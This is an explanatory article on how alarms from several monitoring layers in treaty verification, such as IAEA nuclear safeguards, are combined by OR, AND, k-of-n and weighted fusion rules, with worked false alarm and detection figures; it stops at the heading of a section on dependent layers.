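# Combining alarms from several monitoring layers in treaty verification: fusion rules and false alarm rates

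## What is a false alarm in treaty monitoring, and why can another layer make matters worse?

Treaty verification means checking whether the states that joined an agreement are keeping to it. The best-known case is nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. They measure the material, seal containers and run cameras. The agency's analysts also use satellite images and trade records, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes. Each source of evidence that can raise its own alarm is a *layer*. A *fusion rule* combines the layers' reports into one finding about the state.

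Another layer gives one more chance to catch a violation, but also one more chance to accuse a state that has broken no rule. Suppose one layer catches 60 per cent of violations and raises an alarm in 2 per cent of the years in which the state is complying, and a second, independent layer performs equally well. If an alarm from either layer counts, false alarms nearly double. If both layers must raise an alarm, the pair catches 36 per cent of violations, fewer than the first layer alone.

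The fusion rule produces a *system alarm*, which is a technical finding. An *accusation* is a formal charge that a state or treaty body must decide to make. But a system that often raises alarms about complying states will eventually lead someone to accuse one of them, or lead everyone to ignore its alarms.

### Two errors and a threshold

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, model inspection as a contest between an Inspectorate and an Operator, which may be a company or a state. The Inspectorate cannot see directly what the Operator has done, so it must decide from noisy evidence whether the Operator is complying or in violation. It makes an error if it raises an alarm when the Operator is complying, which is a *false alarm*, or stays silent when the Operator is in violation, which is a missed violation.

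Two probabilities describe a monitoring layer. Its false alarm probability, p_F, is the chance that it alarms when the state is complying. Its detection probability, p_D, is the chance that it alarms when the state is violating, so it misses a violation with probability 1 − p_D. Both probabilities need a stated place and period, because a camera that runs for ten years has more chances to alarm than one that runs for a week. The unit here is the *site-year*, which is one site monitored for one year. P_F and P_D denote the same probabilities for the whole system, after fusion.

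A false alarm can occur even when every instrument works properly. Nuclear accountants compare the amount of material recorded in a plant's books with the amount measured, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, even at an honest plant, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA glossary describes the usual test, which assumes that the difference at an honest plant follows a bell curve centred on zero and calls for a closer look when it falls more than two or three standard deviations away. About one balance in 22 at an honest plant falls outside limits of two standard deviations, and about one in 370 falls outside limits of three. The agency generally sets the false alarm probability at about 1 per cent before the test, to limit the number of discrepancies that someone must investigate.

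The *threshold* is the limit above which a discrepancy triggers an alarm. Raising it reduces false alarms at honest plants, but it also lets someone who removes material and adjusts the books to match hide a larger loss within the measurement error.

The trade can be put in numbers. Suppose that a layer produces a reading with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 under compliance and on 2.31 under violation, and that it alarms when the reading is high. (The 2.31 is an invented figure.) Moving the threshold gives these pairs:

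| Threshold | p_F | p_D |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| 2.33 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 2.05 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

A plot of p_D against p_F for every possible threshold is the layer's *receiver operating characteristic*, a name from radar engineering. The curve starts where both are 0, because the only way to rule out false alarms is never to alarm. It ends where the layer always alarms and both are 1. The diagonal between these two points shows the result of ignoring the evidence and flipping a (possibly biased) coin, so a useful layer's curve lies above it. Changing the threshold moves the layer along its curve, but raising the curve requires better measurements or a better way of using the existing ones.

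### The best rule for a given false alarm probability

In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) gave an exact answer, with proof, to the question of how best to use the evidence. They argued that no test based on probability can by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false, but that such a test can provide a "rule of behaviour" that will not lead its user wrong too often in the long run. A p_F of 0.01 therefore describes how often false alarms would occur over hundreds of complying site-years, and it does not give the probability that the state now under suspicion is innocent.

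They compared the two errors to Laplace's old problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics can only show how to control and minimise the two risks, and they left it to the investigator to decide the balance between them.

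Suppose, then, that the parties have settled on a false alarm probability they can live with. The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the rule that catches the most violations at that price. For each possible piece of evidence x, compute the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable x is under violation than under compliance, and alarm when it is large enough:

L(x) = P(x | violation) / P(x | compliance) ≥ k

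Here k is the number that brings the false alarm probability to the agreed level. No other rule with the same false alarm probability has a higher detection probability.

To see why, suppose the false alarm probability has a fixed limit. Adding a reading to the list that triggers an alarm raises the false alarm probability by that reading's probability under compliance, and raises the detection probability by its probability under violation. Detection is highest when readings are added in descending order of the ratio of the second probability to the first, until the limit is reached. Swapping a reading on that list for one off it with the same probability under compliance cannot increase detection.

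The likelihood-ratio test can perform noticeably better than a merely reasonable test. Neyman and Pearson took five measurements from a population with a known mean and tested whether its standard deviation was larger than supposed, fixing the chance of a false rejection at 1 per cent. When the true standard deviation was twice the supposed one, the likelihood-ratio test missed the difference 42 per cent of the time. A test on the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, missed it 49 per cent of the time.

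The best alarm rule may also be counterintuitive. Avenhaus and Krieger work through a case in which readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under legal behaviour, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 under illegal behaviour. The likelihood-ratio rule alarms at both high and very low readings, because a violator's readings are more scattered as well as higher on average. At a false alarm probability of 0.05, it catches about 40 per cent of violations, compared with about 37 per cent for the intuitive rule of alarming only at high readings. When the false alarm probability is above about 0.84, the intuitive rule catches fewer violations than alarming at random with the same false alarm probability.

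The lemma in this form compares two fully specified hypotheses, which is a serious limitation for treaties because "violation" is seldom one specific thing. If every violation pushes a reading upwards and leaves its scatter unchanged, the same test is best whatever the size of the push. In other cases, the best test against one violation is a poor test against another. The IAEA glossary distinguishes a diverter who alters the books from one who takes material out of containers and leaves the books as they were. The first diversion shows up, if at all, in the balance of material unaccounted for. To catch the second, an inspector has to measure the containers and compare the results with the operator's declaration. A p_D therefore always belongs to a stated violation, and a violator who knows the tests will pick the violation with the lowest p_D. For this reason, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus,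 Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) places inspection in a game-theoretic framework that extends the statistical test.

### Minimising expected cost instead

A second approach does not fix the false alarm probability at all. It puts a cost on each error and looks for the rule with the lowest expected cost. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, set the two approaches side by side and point out what this one, the *Bayesian* criterion, requires: the costs, and also a prior probability of violation, meaning how probable a violation was before any evidence came in. If correct findings cost nothing, the rule is to alarm when

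L(x) ≥ [P(compliance) × cost of a false alarm] / [P(violation) × cost of a missed violation]

Both approaches use the same likelihood ratio to weigh the evidence, but they derive the threshold differently. If a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false alarm and one site-year in 100 contains a violation, the threshold is (0.99 × 1) / (0.01 × 10), or 9.9. Evidence 30 times as probable under violation as under compliance is then enough for an alarm. If only one site-year in 1,000 contains a violation, the threshold rises to 99.9 and the same evidence falls well short.

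This approach may well be better for a company testing its own products. For a treaty, the prior is awkward because somebody would have to write down how probable it is that a named member is cheating, and that member would probably want to influence the estimate. The losses from wrong decisions are not much easier to set, since a false alarm often hurts the inspecting side as well as the inspected one, as Akira Okada notes in his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger. States could plausibly negotiate a ceiling on false alarms without first agreeing on who is trustworthy. But any threshold k also minimizes the expected loss for some combination of priors and losses, so parties who agree on a false alarm probability have accepted such a combination, whether or not anyone has worked it out.

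### Several layers and one centre

In the engineering literature, a system with several layers usually has a set of sensors that each send a condensed report to a *fusion centre*. In the basic version that Viswanathan and Varshney analyse, the sensors do not communicate with one another and the centre sends nothing back. Condensing loses information, so this system performs somewhat worse than one that gives the centre all the raw data, but it needs less communication and can be cheaper and more reliable. States have another reason to prefer it, because raw data from a plant may reveal technology. In a treaty, the fusion centre would be a central body that receives the layers' alarms and applies the agreed rule.

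The mathematics is manageable when the layers are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among complying site-years an alarm from one layer doesn't change the probability of an alarm from another, and the same holds among violating site-years. Suppose a storage hall has a seal on each cask and a camera over the door. A theft can set off both, so over many site-years the seals and camera will tend to alarm together, but they can still be conditionally independent. In complying years, their alarms are independent if the seals false-alarm because their wire grows brittle and the camera because of passing headlights, but not if both run off the same power supply and a power cut trips both. With p_F = 0.02 each, two independent layers false-alarm together in one complying site-year in 2,500. If power cuts cause all their false alarms, they do so in one in 50.

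If the layers' reports are conditionally independent, the probability of a pattern of reports is the product of their separate probabilities, so the layers' likelihood ratios multiply.

Now take six layers, the number in a 2025 proposal for verifying an international agreement on AI. Suppose each has p_F = 0.02 and p_D = 0.6 per site-year. Assume also that the layers are conditionally independent under both compliance and violation, that each reports only "alarm" or "no alarm", that each can detect the violation in question, and that no adversary controls any of them. These numbers are invented for illustration, but they are loosely comparable to the IAEA's figures. The agency's typical false alarm probability is 1 per cent, and it plans its sampling for detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. However, the 1 per cent applies to a statistical test on nuclear accounts, not to a site-year,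 and according to the glossary, the detection probability achieved can fall below the planned level because an instrument may fail to recognise a defective item.

In this example, an alarm from one layer multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.02, or 30, and silence multiplies it by 0.4/0.98, or about 0.41. If a site has only one layer and it alarms, the ratio is 30, which is fairly strong evidence of a violation. If the site has five more layers and all five stay silent, the ratio drops to 30 × 0.41⁵, or about 0.34, so this pattern is about three times as probable under compliance as under a violation. With two alarms and four silent layers, the ratio is about 25.

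Another layer can make matters worse if the central body keeps treating any single alarm as enough and disregards the silence of the other layers. It could always avoid this by ignoring the new layer, which would keep performance as it was.

Six layers that report only alarm or no alarm can produce 64 different patterns. A fusion rule assigns a finding to each pattern, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible rules, nearly all of them unreasonable. Viswanathan and Varshney report that for identical sensors with identical thresholds, the optimal rule has the *k-of-n* form, in which the system alarms if at least k of the n layers do. The central body then only has to choose k, from one to six.

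## How do OR, AND and k-of-n rules trade missed violations against false alarms?

A k-of-n rule raises an alarm when at least k of the n monitoring layers do. In the *OR rule*, k is 1, so an alarm from any layer is enough. In the *AND rule*, k equals n, so every layer must alarm. The other counting rules fall between these two, and raising k reduces false alarms but increases missed violations.

How many more follows from a short calculation. Take n conditionally independent layers, and let p be the probability that any one of them alarms. Under OR, the system stays silent only if all n layers do, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Under AND, all n must alarm:

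OR: P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

AND: P = p^n

For k-of-n, start with one particular set of i layers. These i alarm and the other n − i stay silent with probability p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i). There are C(n, i) ways to choose i layers from n, and the system alarms for every i from k upwards, so

k-of-n: P = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i), summed from i = k to i = n

This sum is the upper tail of the binomial distribution. Substituting p_F for p gives P_F, and substituting p_D gives P_D. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), a thesis on sensor networks under attack, also gives the OR and AND formulas for layers with different probabilities, where products of the layers' separate probabilities replace the powers.

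Here are all six counting rules for the invented example of six layers, each with p_F = 0.02 and p_D = 0.6 per site-year:

| Rule | P_F | Complying site-years per false alarm | P_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR (1-of-6) | 11.4% | 9 | 99.6% |
| 2-of-6 | 0.57% | 176 | 95.9% |
| 3-of-6 | 0.015% | 6,500 | 82.1% |
| 4-of-6 | about 2 in a million | 430,000 | 54.4% |
| 5-of-6 | about 2 in 100 million | 53 million | 23.3% |
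| AND (6-of-6) | about 6 in 100 billion | 16 billion | 4.7% |

Requiring two alarms instead of one divides the false alarm probability by 20 and lowers detection by less than four percentage points. Requiring a third divides the false alarm probability by another 37 but lowers detection by a further 14 points, and requiring a fourth lowers detection by 28 more. The AND rule, which requires every layer to alarm, misses 19 violations in 20, and its false alarm probability is far lower than any treaty could need.

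The table also shows why a treaty should state k as a number rather than require "a majority of the layers", which is ambiguous. The thesis defines a majority as k = n/2, whereas *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict majority as more than half. With six layers, the first definition gives 3-of-6, which catches 82 per cent of violations, and the second gives 4-of-6, which catches 54 per cent.

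The thesis recommends these rules for cases where the fusion centre knows nothing in advance about the sensors. Abdelkader and colleagues point out that the centre still needs statistical information or validation data to choose a k that meets a stated false alarm probability, although it can count alarms without them. They add that the centre must adjust k when reports are missing. If one of the six layers is down for maintenance for a year and the central body keeps k at 2, P_F drops to 0.38 per cent and P_D to 91.3 per cent, which may be tolerable. Under AND, if the central body treats a missing report as no alarm, the system cannot raise an alarm until the layer is working again.

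### An extra alarm should never clear a state

Counting rules are only a few of the possible fusion rules, but they are all *monotone*, as any sensible rule must be. This means that changing one layer's report from silence to alarm never changes the system's finding from violation to compliance. The rule "alarm if exactly one layer alarms" is not monotone, so a violator who had set off one sensor could clear himself by setting off a second.

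The proof that the best rule is monotone uses the likelihood ratio. If the layers are conditionally independent, switching one layer's report from silence to alarm multiplies the ratio for the whole pattern by

[p_D / p_F] ÷ [(1 − p_D) / (1 − p_F)]

In the example, the factor is 30 ÷ 0.41, or about 73. It is above 1 for any layer that alarms more often under violation than under compliance. So if a pattern of reports reaches the threshold, the same pattern with one more alarm does too. This depends on the layers being independent. If a power cut can trip all six layers, six simultaneous alarms may be weaker evidence than two.

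Monotonicity removes nearly all the candidates. With four layers there are 65,536 possible rules, and Viswanathan and Varshney report that only 168 are monotone. With five layers, 7,581 remain out of about 4.3 billion. With six, 7,828,354 remain, which is still too many to negotiate over one at a time. Only six of those are the counting rules in the table. Some non-counting rules are useful when the layers watch different things.

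### What a seventh layer does

Suppose the parties add a seventh layer that performs exactly like the other six. The effect depends on whether they also raise k:

| Change | P_F | P_D |
|---|---|---|
| OR of six → OR of seven | 11.4% → 13.2% | 99.6% → 99.8% |
| 2-of-6 → 2-of-7 | 0.57% → 0.79% | 95.9% → 98.1% |
| 2-of-6 → 3-of-7 | 0.57% → 0.026% | 95.9% → 90.4% |
| AND of six → AND of seven | 6 in 100 billion → 1 in a trillion | 4.7% → 2.8% |

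If k stays fixed, the new layer changes the finding only when exactly k − 1 of the old layers alarm and the new one does too. This adds p × P(exactly k − 1 of n) to the system's alarm probability under both compliance and violation, so P_F and P_D both rise. If k goes up by one, the system loses the alarms in which exactly k old layers alarm and the new one does not, so P_F and P_D both fall.

With a plain count of identical layers, then, one more layer never reduces both kinds of error at once. This is partly a matter of rounding, since k has to be a whole number and moving from 2-of-6 to 3-of-7 raises the required share of alarms from 33 to 43 per cent. If the parties add three layers and keep the share at a third, both errors fall:

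| Rule | P_F | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-6 | 0.57% | 4.1% |
| 3-of-9 | 0.061% | 2.5% |
| 4-of-12 | 0.007% | 1.5% |

Duan, Yang and Scharf (2012), in *Optimal Local Detection for Sensor Fusion by Large Deviation Analysis*, give the general result. Let k be a fixed share θ of n, with θ between p_F and p_D. For large n, P_F then shrinks roughly as e^(−n × D(θ, p_F)), and the probability of a miss as e^(−n × D(θ, p_D)), where

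D(θ, p) = θ ln(θ/p) + (1 − θ) ln[(1 − θ)/(1 − p)]

D measures how far the required share of alarms, θ, is from the expected share. With θ = 1/3, D is about 0.68 under compliance and 0.14 under violation. Once there are many layers, each added layer cuts false alarms by about half and misses by about 13 per cent.

OR and AND get no such benefit because the share of layers they require to alarm does not stay between p_F and p_D as layers are added. Under OR the share is 1/n, which falls below p_F once there are more than 50 layers in the example. With 50, the system already raises a false alarm in 64 per cent of complying site-years. Under AND the share is always 1, above any realistic p_D. Viswanathan and Varshney cite a consistent result, that both rules are suboptimal for a large number of sensors. But a treaty is unlikely to have that many layers. Even twelve independent layers that can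 all detect the same violation would be hard to find, so the practical choice is among small values of n and k, where OR and AND are still worth considering.

### When OR or AND is worth its price

Defenders of OR usually argue that a missed violation would be catastrophic. The Bayesian criterion shows how much worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be to justify the rule. If one site-year in 100 contains a violation, the likelihood ratio must exceed 99 divided by the number of times a miss is worse than a false alarm. A single alarm among the six layers has a likelihood ratio of only 0.34, so a miss would have to be about 290 times worse than a false alarm to justify acting on it. Two alarms have a ratio of 25, so a miss would have to be only about four times worse.

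OR has the lowest expected loss of the six rules only if a miss is at least about 290 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is between about 4 and 290 times as bad, 2-of-6 has the lowest expected loss. If violations are rarer, OR requires a higher ratio, about 2,900 when they occur in one site-year in 1,000. A ratio that high may be reasonable for a violation that could lead to a war or do irreversible harm, but assuming it is a much stronger claim than saying that a miss is worse than a false alarm, which would be true at a ratio of 2.

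At one violation in 100 site-years, AND over six layers is justified only if a false alarm is about 100,000 times as bad as a miss. That is an even more extreme view, and it is hard to see why anyone who held it would want a monitoring system. With two layers, one alarm and one silence give a likelihood ratio of about 12, so requiring both alarms is better unless a miss is more than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. AND makes sense for two layers that both detect the same violation, where a wrongful accusation would do real damage, but it becomes harder to justify with each added layer.

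Designers of intruder alarms have long faced the same choice. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military standard for electronic security systems, recommends AND where nuisance alarms are a concern and calls OR "more secure". In its examples, a critical asset requires 99 per cent detection, and vendors rate a buried cable and a fence-mounted sensor at 95 per cent each. If the two sensors are independent, OR raises detection to 99.75 per cent, which meets the requirement. AND lowers it to 90.25 per cent, below even the 95 per cent required in the examples for less important assets.

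This preference for OR doesn't automatically carry over to treaties, where a false alarm can do more harm. When a fence alarm goes off for no reason, a guard can look at a screen and see a deer, so the mistake does little harm. A false alarm about a state's compliance may take months to clear up, and rivals may use it in the meantime. OR is easier to defend when a system alarm leads only to a cheap, private check than when the alarm is likely to become public.

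### When layers watch different violations

The calculations so far assume that every layer can detect the violation. IAEA guidance on protecting nuclear plants from intruders describes a case in which this assumption fails. Some detectors combine a microwave sensor and an infrared sensor in one housing and alarm only if both respond. The microwave sensor is better at detecting movement towards or away from it, while the infrared sensor is better at detecting movement across its field of view. An intruder who is easy for one sensor to detect is harder for the other, so the AND rule makes the pair less sensitive than either sensor alone. Where detection matters more, the guidance suggests mounting the two separately, at right angles and with overlapping coverage.

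Treaty layers may differ far more than this. A satellite can see a new building but not a falsified logbook, and an inspector who reads the logbook may never hear of a building that the state hasn't declared. Suppose that a layer which cannot see a violation still false-alarms at its usual 2 per cent. The next table gives P_D for the six-layer example according to how many layers can see the violation:

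| Layers that can see it | OR | 2-of-6 | 3-of-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 66.5% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 39.8% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 5.9% | 0.2% |

When only one layer can detect the violation, 2-of-6 catches it 5.9 per cent of the time. This almost always requires that layer to alarm and one of the other five to raise a false alarm in the same year. P_F is 0.57 per cent in every row of that column, so a test at honest sites would not reveal this weakness. A state that knows what each layer can detect will choose the violation in the bottom row, so the detection rate of 2-of-6 against such a state is 5.9 per cent rather than 95.9 per cent.

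The strongest argument for OR applies when each layer watches a different kind of violation. The silence of five layers is then no evidence about the kind that the sixth one watches, so a rule that requires a second alarm requires confirmation that the other layers cannot provide. This argument holds even if a miss would not be catastrophic. The theorem that favours k-of-n does not apply here, because it assumes identical sensors. Where sensors differ, Abdelkader and colleagues describe equal voting as a choice made for simplicity.

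But the parties do not have to choose between OR and a count across all six layers. Suppose one layer, A, is the only one that can see violation X, while the other five can all see violation Y and A cannot. A mixed rule alarms if A alarms or if at least two of the other five do. It is monotone, but it is not a k-of-n rule:

| Rule | P_F | P_D for X | P_D for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 11.4% | 63.8% | 99.0% |
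| 2-of-6 | 0.57% | 5.9% | 91.4% |
| A, or 2 of the other 5 | 2.4% | 60.2% | 91.5% |

Compared with 2-of-6, the mixed rule catches X about ten times as often and Y equally often. Its false alarm probability is about a fifth of OR's. To write such a rule, the parties have to work out in advance which layers can detect which violations, and I expect that to be harder than agreeing on k.

Most of the mixed rule's false alarms come from A. Any rule that lets A raise a system alarm alone has a P_F at least as high as A's own p_F, here 2 per cent. Requiring alarms from the other layers as well lowers P_F, but it also lowers P_D for X, because those layers carry no information about X. For a violation that only one layer can detect, no fusion rule can outperform that layer's own receiver operating characteristic. If 2 per cent is too many false alarms, the parties have to raise A's threshold, improve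 A, or find a second layer that can detect X.

### The rules had different false alarm probabilities

These tables do not show that any rule uses the evidence better than another. In the six-layer example, OR catches 99.6 per cent of violations with a P_F of 11.4 per cent, while AND catches 4.7 per cent with a P_F of almost zero. Each layer kept the same threshold under every rule, which particularly disadvantages AND. The IAEA guidance notes that when two sensors must both respond, designers can set each to high sensitivity without the nuisance alarms that a single sensor would produce. Layers under OR could likewise use stricter thresholds. A fair comparison sets every rule to the same P_F and then compares P_D, as *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) does at a P_F of 1 per cent. Such a comparison may rank the rules differently.

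## How should unequal layers be weighted, and where should each set its threshold?

Counting alarms gives each one the same weight. That suits six identical layers, but real layers differ: one may catch nearly every violation, while another catches few but almost never raises a false alarm. A central body that knows each layer's p_D and p_F can do better by weighting the alarms than by counting them. If it can also choose each layer's threshold, it can improve further, though the best choice is harder to find.

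### Weights for layers with fixed thresholds

Suppose the thresholds are fixed and the layers are conditionally independent. The layers' likelihood ratios then multiply, and taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each alarming layer adds ln(p_D/p_F) and each silent layer adds ln[(1 − p_D)/(1 − p_F)]. The system alarms when

Σ ln(p_D/p_F) over alarming layers + Σ ln[(1 − p_D)/(1 − p_F)] over silent layers ≥ ln k

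Chair and Varshney derived this rule in 1986, and Viswanathan and Varshney describe it as a weighted sum whose weights reflect each sensor's quality. The original rule sets k from the prior probability of a violation and the losses assigned to the two errors. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, used the same sum but chose k to meet a fixed false alarm probability. Their version needs no prior, so it suits a treaty better.

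Take three invented layers:

| Layer | p_D | p_F | Weight of an alarm | Weight of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | +4.50 | −2.29 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | +1.79 | −0.81 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.01 | +3.40 | −0.35 |

Layer C catches half as many violations as B, but its alarm carries nearly twice the weight. The weight of an alarm depends on the ratio of p_D to p_F, and C's alarms are 30 times as probable under violation as under compliance, against 6 times for B. C's silence is weak evidence of compliance, because C stays silent in 70 per cent of violations as well as in 99 per cent of complying years. A's silence is much stronger evidence, since A misses only one violation in ten. A whistleblower channel might resemble C, if most violations produce no whistleblower and false reports are rare. But its p_F would be hard to measure, so the weight of its alarm would be uncertain.

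With three layers there are eight possible patterns of reports, here in order of their total weight:

| Layers that alarm | Sum | Probability under compliance | Probability under violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 9.69 | 0.001% | 16.2% |
| A and C | 7.09 | 0.009% | 10.8% |
| A and B | 5.95 | 0.099% | 37.8% |
| A | 3.34 | 0.89% | 25.2% |
| B and C | 2.90 | 0.099% | 1.8% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.89% | 1.2% |
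| B | −0.85 | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| None | −3.45 | 88.2% | 2.8% |

If one site-year in 100 contains a violation and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, k is 9.9 and ln k is 2.29. The system then alarms on the top five patterns, which gives a P_F of 1.10 per cent and a P_D of 91.8 per cent. If the violation rate is only one site-year in 1,000, ln k rises to 4.60 and the system alarms on only the top three patterns, so P_F falls to 0.11 per cent and P_D to 64.8 per cent.

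A 2-of-3 count alarms when B and C do but not when only A does, although an alarm from A alone is stronger evidence. It therefore misses the quarter of all violations in which only A alarms.

The table also shows that only certain values of P_F are available to the parties. None lies between 0.11 and 1.0 per cent, because adding the pattern "A alone" to the alarm rule raises P_F by 0.89 percentage points at once. Thomopoulos and colleagues fill such gaps by randomising whether the centre alarms on the borderline pattern. This is mathematically sound, but a state would be unlikely to accept a finding against it that depended on a random draw. Moving a layer's threshold slightly is a better way to reach a P_F in between.

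When a layer switches from silence to alarm, the sum rises by the difference between its two weights, which is 6.79 for A, 3.75 for C and 2.60 for B. A treaty can often replace these logarithmic values with rougher numbers, because the rule depends only on which patterns reach the threshold. Here the parties could give A two votes and B and C one vote each, and require at least two votes for a system alarm, which would select exactly the top five patterns.

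If all n layers have the same p_D and p_F, every alarm raises the sum by the same amount, and the rule depends only on the number of alarms. The system alarms when that number is at least

{ln k + n ln[(1 − p_F)/(1 − p_D)]} / ln{[p_D(1 − p_F)]/[p_F(1 − p_D)]}

For six layers with p_D = 0.6 and p_F = 0.02, the sum is −5.38 when all are silent and rises by 4.30 with each alarm. With ln k at 2.29, the formula gives 1.8 alarms, which rounds up to two. The best rule is therefore 2-of-6, the same rule as the comparison of expected losses gave.

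When layers differ only slightly, counting alarms works almost as well as weighting them. Thomopoulos and colleagues give an example with five sensors that all have a p_F of 5 per cent, with p_D ranging from 91 to 95 per cent. An alarm from the weakest sensor raises the weighted sum by 5.3 and one from the strongest raises it by 5.9, so any three alarms outweigh any two. Weighting is worth the added complexity when layers differ as much as A, B and C do.

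Thomopoulos and colleagues also proved that, for identical layers that report only pass or fail at fixed thresholds, three is the smallest number whose fusion can improve on a single layer without raising the false alarm probability. Suppose first that there are two layers, each with p_D = 0.6 and p_F = 0.02. To keep P_F at 2 per cent, the centre must alarm when both layers do and toss a fair coin when only one does, which gives a P_D of 60 per cent, the same as one layer. With three such layers, a 2-of-3 rule improves on a single layer in both detection and false alarms, with a P_D of 64.8 per cent and a P_F of 0.12 per cent.

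### Why each layer should still use a likelihood ratio

The parties can also choose the layers' thresholds, which have been fixed so far. Tenney and Sandell first studied this problem in 1981, for two sensors that each chose between two hypotheses, with no fusion centre and a loss that depended jointly on both decisions. They proved that if the sensors' observations are independent given the true hypothesis, each sensor should compare its own likelihood ratio with a threshold. Tsitsiklis writes in his survey *Decentralized Detection* that their proof already contained the essentials of the general case with many sensors and a fusion centre.

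The reason is that a layer's report affects the finding only when the other reports leave the matter open. Hold the fusion rule and the other layers fixed, and let b_F be the probability, under compliance, that the system alarms if this layer does and not otherwise. Let b_D be the same probability under violation. Then

P_F = a_F + b_F × p_F

P_D = a_D + b_D × p_D

where a_F and a_D are the probabilities that the system alarms whatever this layer reports. None of the a's and b's depends on the layer's own reading, because the layers are independent. Under a monotone rule b_D is never negative, so the layer should get the highest p_D it can for its p_F. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, that means a likelihood-ratio test.

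The same equations show where the threshold belongs. If the aim is the lowest expected cost, the layer should alarm when

L(x) ≥ k × b_F / b_D

with k the threshold that a single layer acting alone would use. Take the six-layer example again and let five layers keep p_D = 0.6 and p_F = 0.02. Under OR, the sixth layer matters only when the other five are silent, which is far more probable under compliance. Its threshold should be 88 times as high as if it worked alone. Under AND, it matters only when the other five have all alarmed, and its threshold should be about 24 million times lower. Under 2-of-6, it matters when exactly one of the others has alarmed, and the correction is a factor of only 1.2.

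The messages that most help the centre can therefore be very bad decisions on their own, so Tsitsiklis warns against reading them as the sensors' tentative verdicts. Under AND, a layer such as an inspection team might have to report "alarm" even when it thinks the evidence points to innocence. The parties would need to agree beforehand that such a report is not an accusation.

### Dividing the false alarms between unequal layers

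Dividing the allowed false alarms evenly between layers can be worse than switching one layer off. Suppose a strong layer's readings average three standard deviations higher under violation than under compliance, and a weak layer's average 1.5 higher. Both layers have bell-shaped errors, and the parties allow a false alarm probability (P_F) of 1 per cent.

| Arrangement | Strong layer's p_F | Weak layer's p_F | P_D |
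|---|---|---|---|
| Strong layer alone | 1.0% | none | 75.0% |
| OR, equal p_F | 0.50% | 0.50% | 71.2% |
| OR, best division | 0.95% | 0.05% | 75.3% |
| AND, equal p_F | 10% | 10% | 56.1% |
| AND, best division | 1.7% | 59% | 77.6% |

Under OR, the layers share a fixed allowance of false alarms. Giving more of it to the weak layer leaves less for the strong layer, where it would lead to more detected violations. The best division gives the strong layer about 95 per cent of the allowance, and the weak layer then adds almost nothing to detection.

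Under AND, the weak layer instead serves as a check on the strong layer's alarms. With its threshold set very low, it alarms in 59 per cent of complying years and in about 96 per cent of violations, so it cancels about two in five of the strong layer's false alarms but few of its correct ones. This allows the strong layer's threshold to be lowered. The gain over the strong layer alone is 2.6 percentage points, which may or may not justify running the weak layer. With equal settings, either rule performs much worse than the strong layer alone.

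### Searching for the best thresholds

In these two-layer cases, one can find the best settings by trying every combination. With more layers, engineers usually use *person-by-person optimisation*. They start from a guess, adjust each layer's threshold in turn while holding everything else fixed, then adjust the fusion rule, and repeat until nothing improves. No step increases the expected loss. According to Tsitsiklis, the method has worked well in practice.

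Adjusting one threshold or rule at a time can still stop short of the best arrangement. For example, a layer may never alarm while the centre ignores it. Changing only the layer's threshold achieves nothing because the centre still ignores the layer, and changing only the centre's rule achieves nothing because the layer still never alarms. Changing both together might catch many more violations. More generally, no single change can improve a best arrangement, but the same may be true of an arrangement that is not the best. Tsitsiklis adds that such an arrangement might not even be the best among those nearby, since small changes to several thresholds at once could still help.

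A fixed false alarm probability makes the search for thresholds harder. If the system is already at the agreed P_F, lowering one layer's threshold breaks the limit, and raising it only reduces detection. Adjusting one layer at a time therefore gets stuck at the starting point, however bad that is, so the search has to move at least two thresholds together. Several early papers avoided this problem by minimising a weighted sum of the false alarm and missed detection probabilities, but Tsitsiklis shows that this method can miss the best thresholds. The curve of achievable P_F and P_D pairs may have a dent in it, and no choice of weights leads to a point inside the dent.

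A complete search avoids these problems but takes more computing. Viswanathan and Varshney describe one that finds the best thresholds for each monotone fusion rule in turn. With six layers there are nearly eight million such rules, and each needs a search over five thresholds, since the limit on P_F fixes the sixth.

Searching over thresholds first is simpler, because the likelihood ratios then determine the fusion rule. If each of six layers has 100 possible readings, it has 101 possible thresholds, and there are about a trillion combinations to check. Using the same threshold for all six layers cuts this to 101. A trillion combinations were too many to check when most of this literature appeared, but a modern computing cluster could do it. Tsitsiklis also reports that moderate changes in the thresholds tend to have little effect on the cost. Finding good thresholds for half a dozen independent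 layers is therefore a manageable calculation, but it is harder to know each layer's p_D and p_F well enough to begin it.

### What is hard when the layers are dependent

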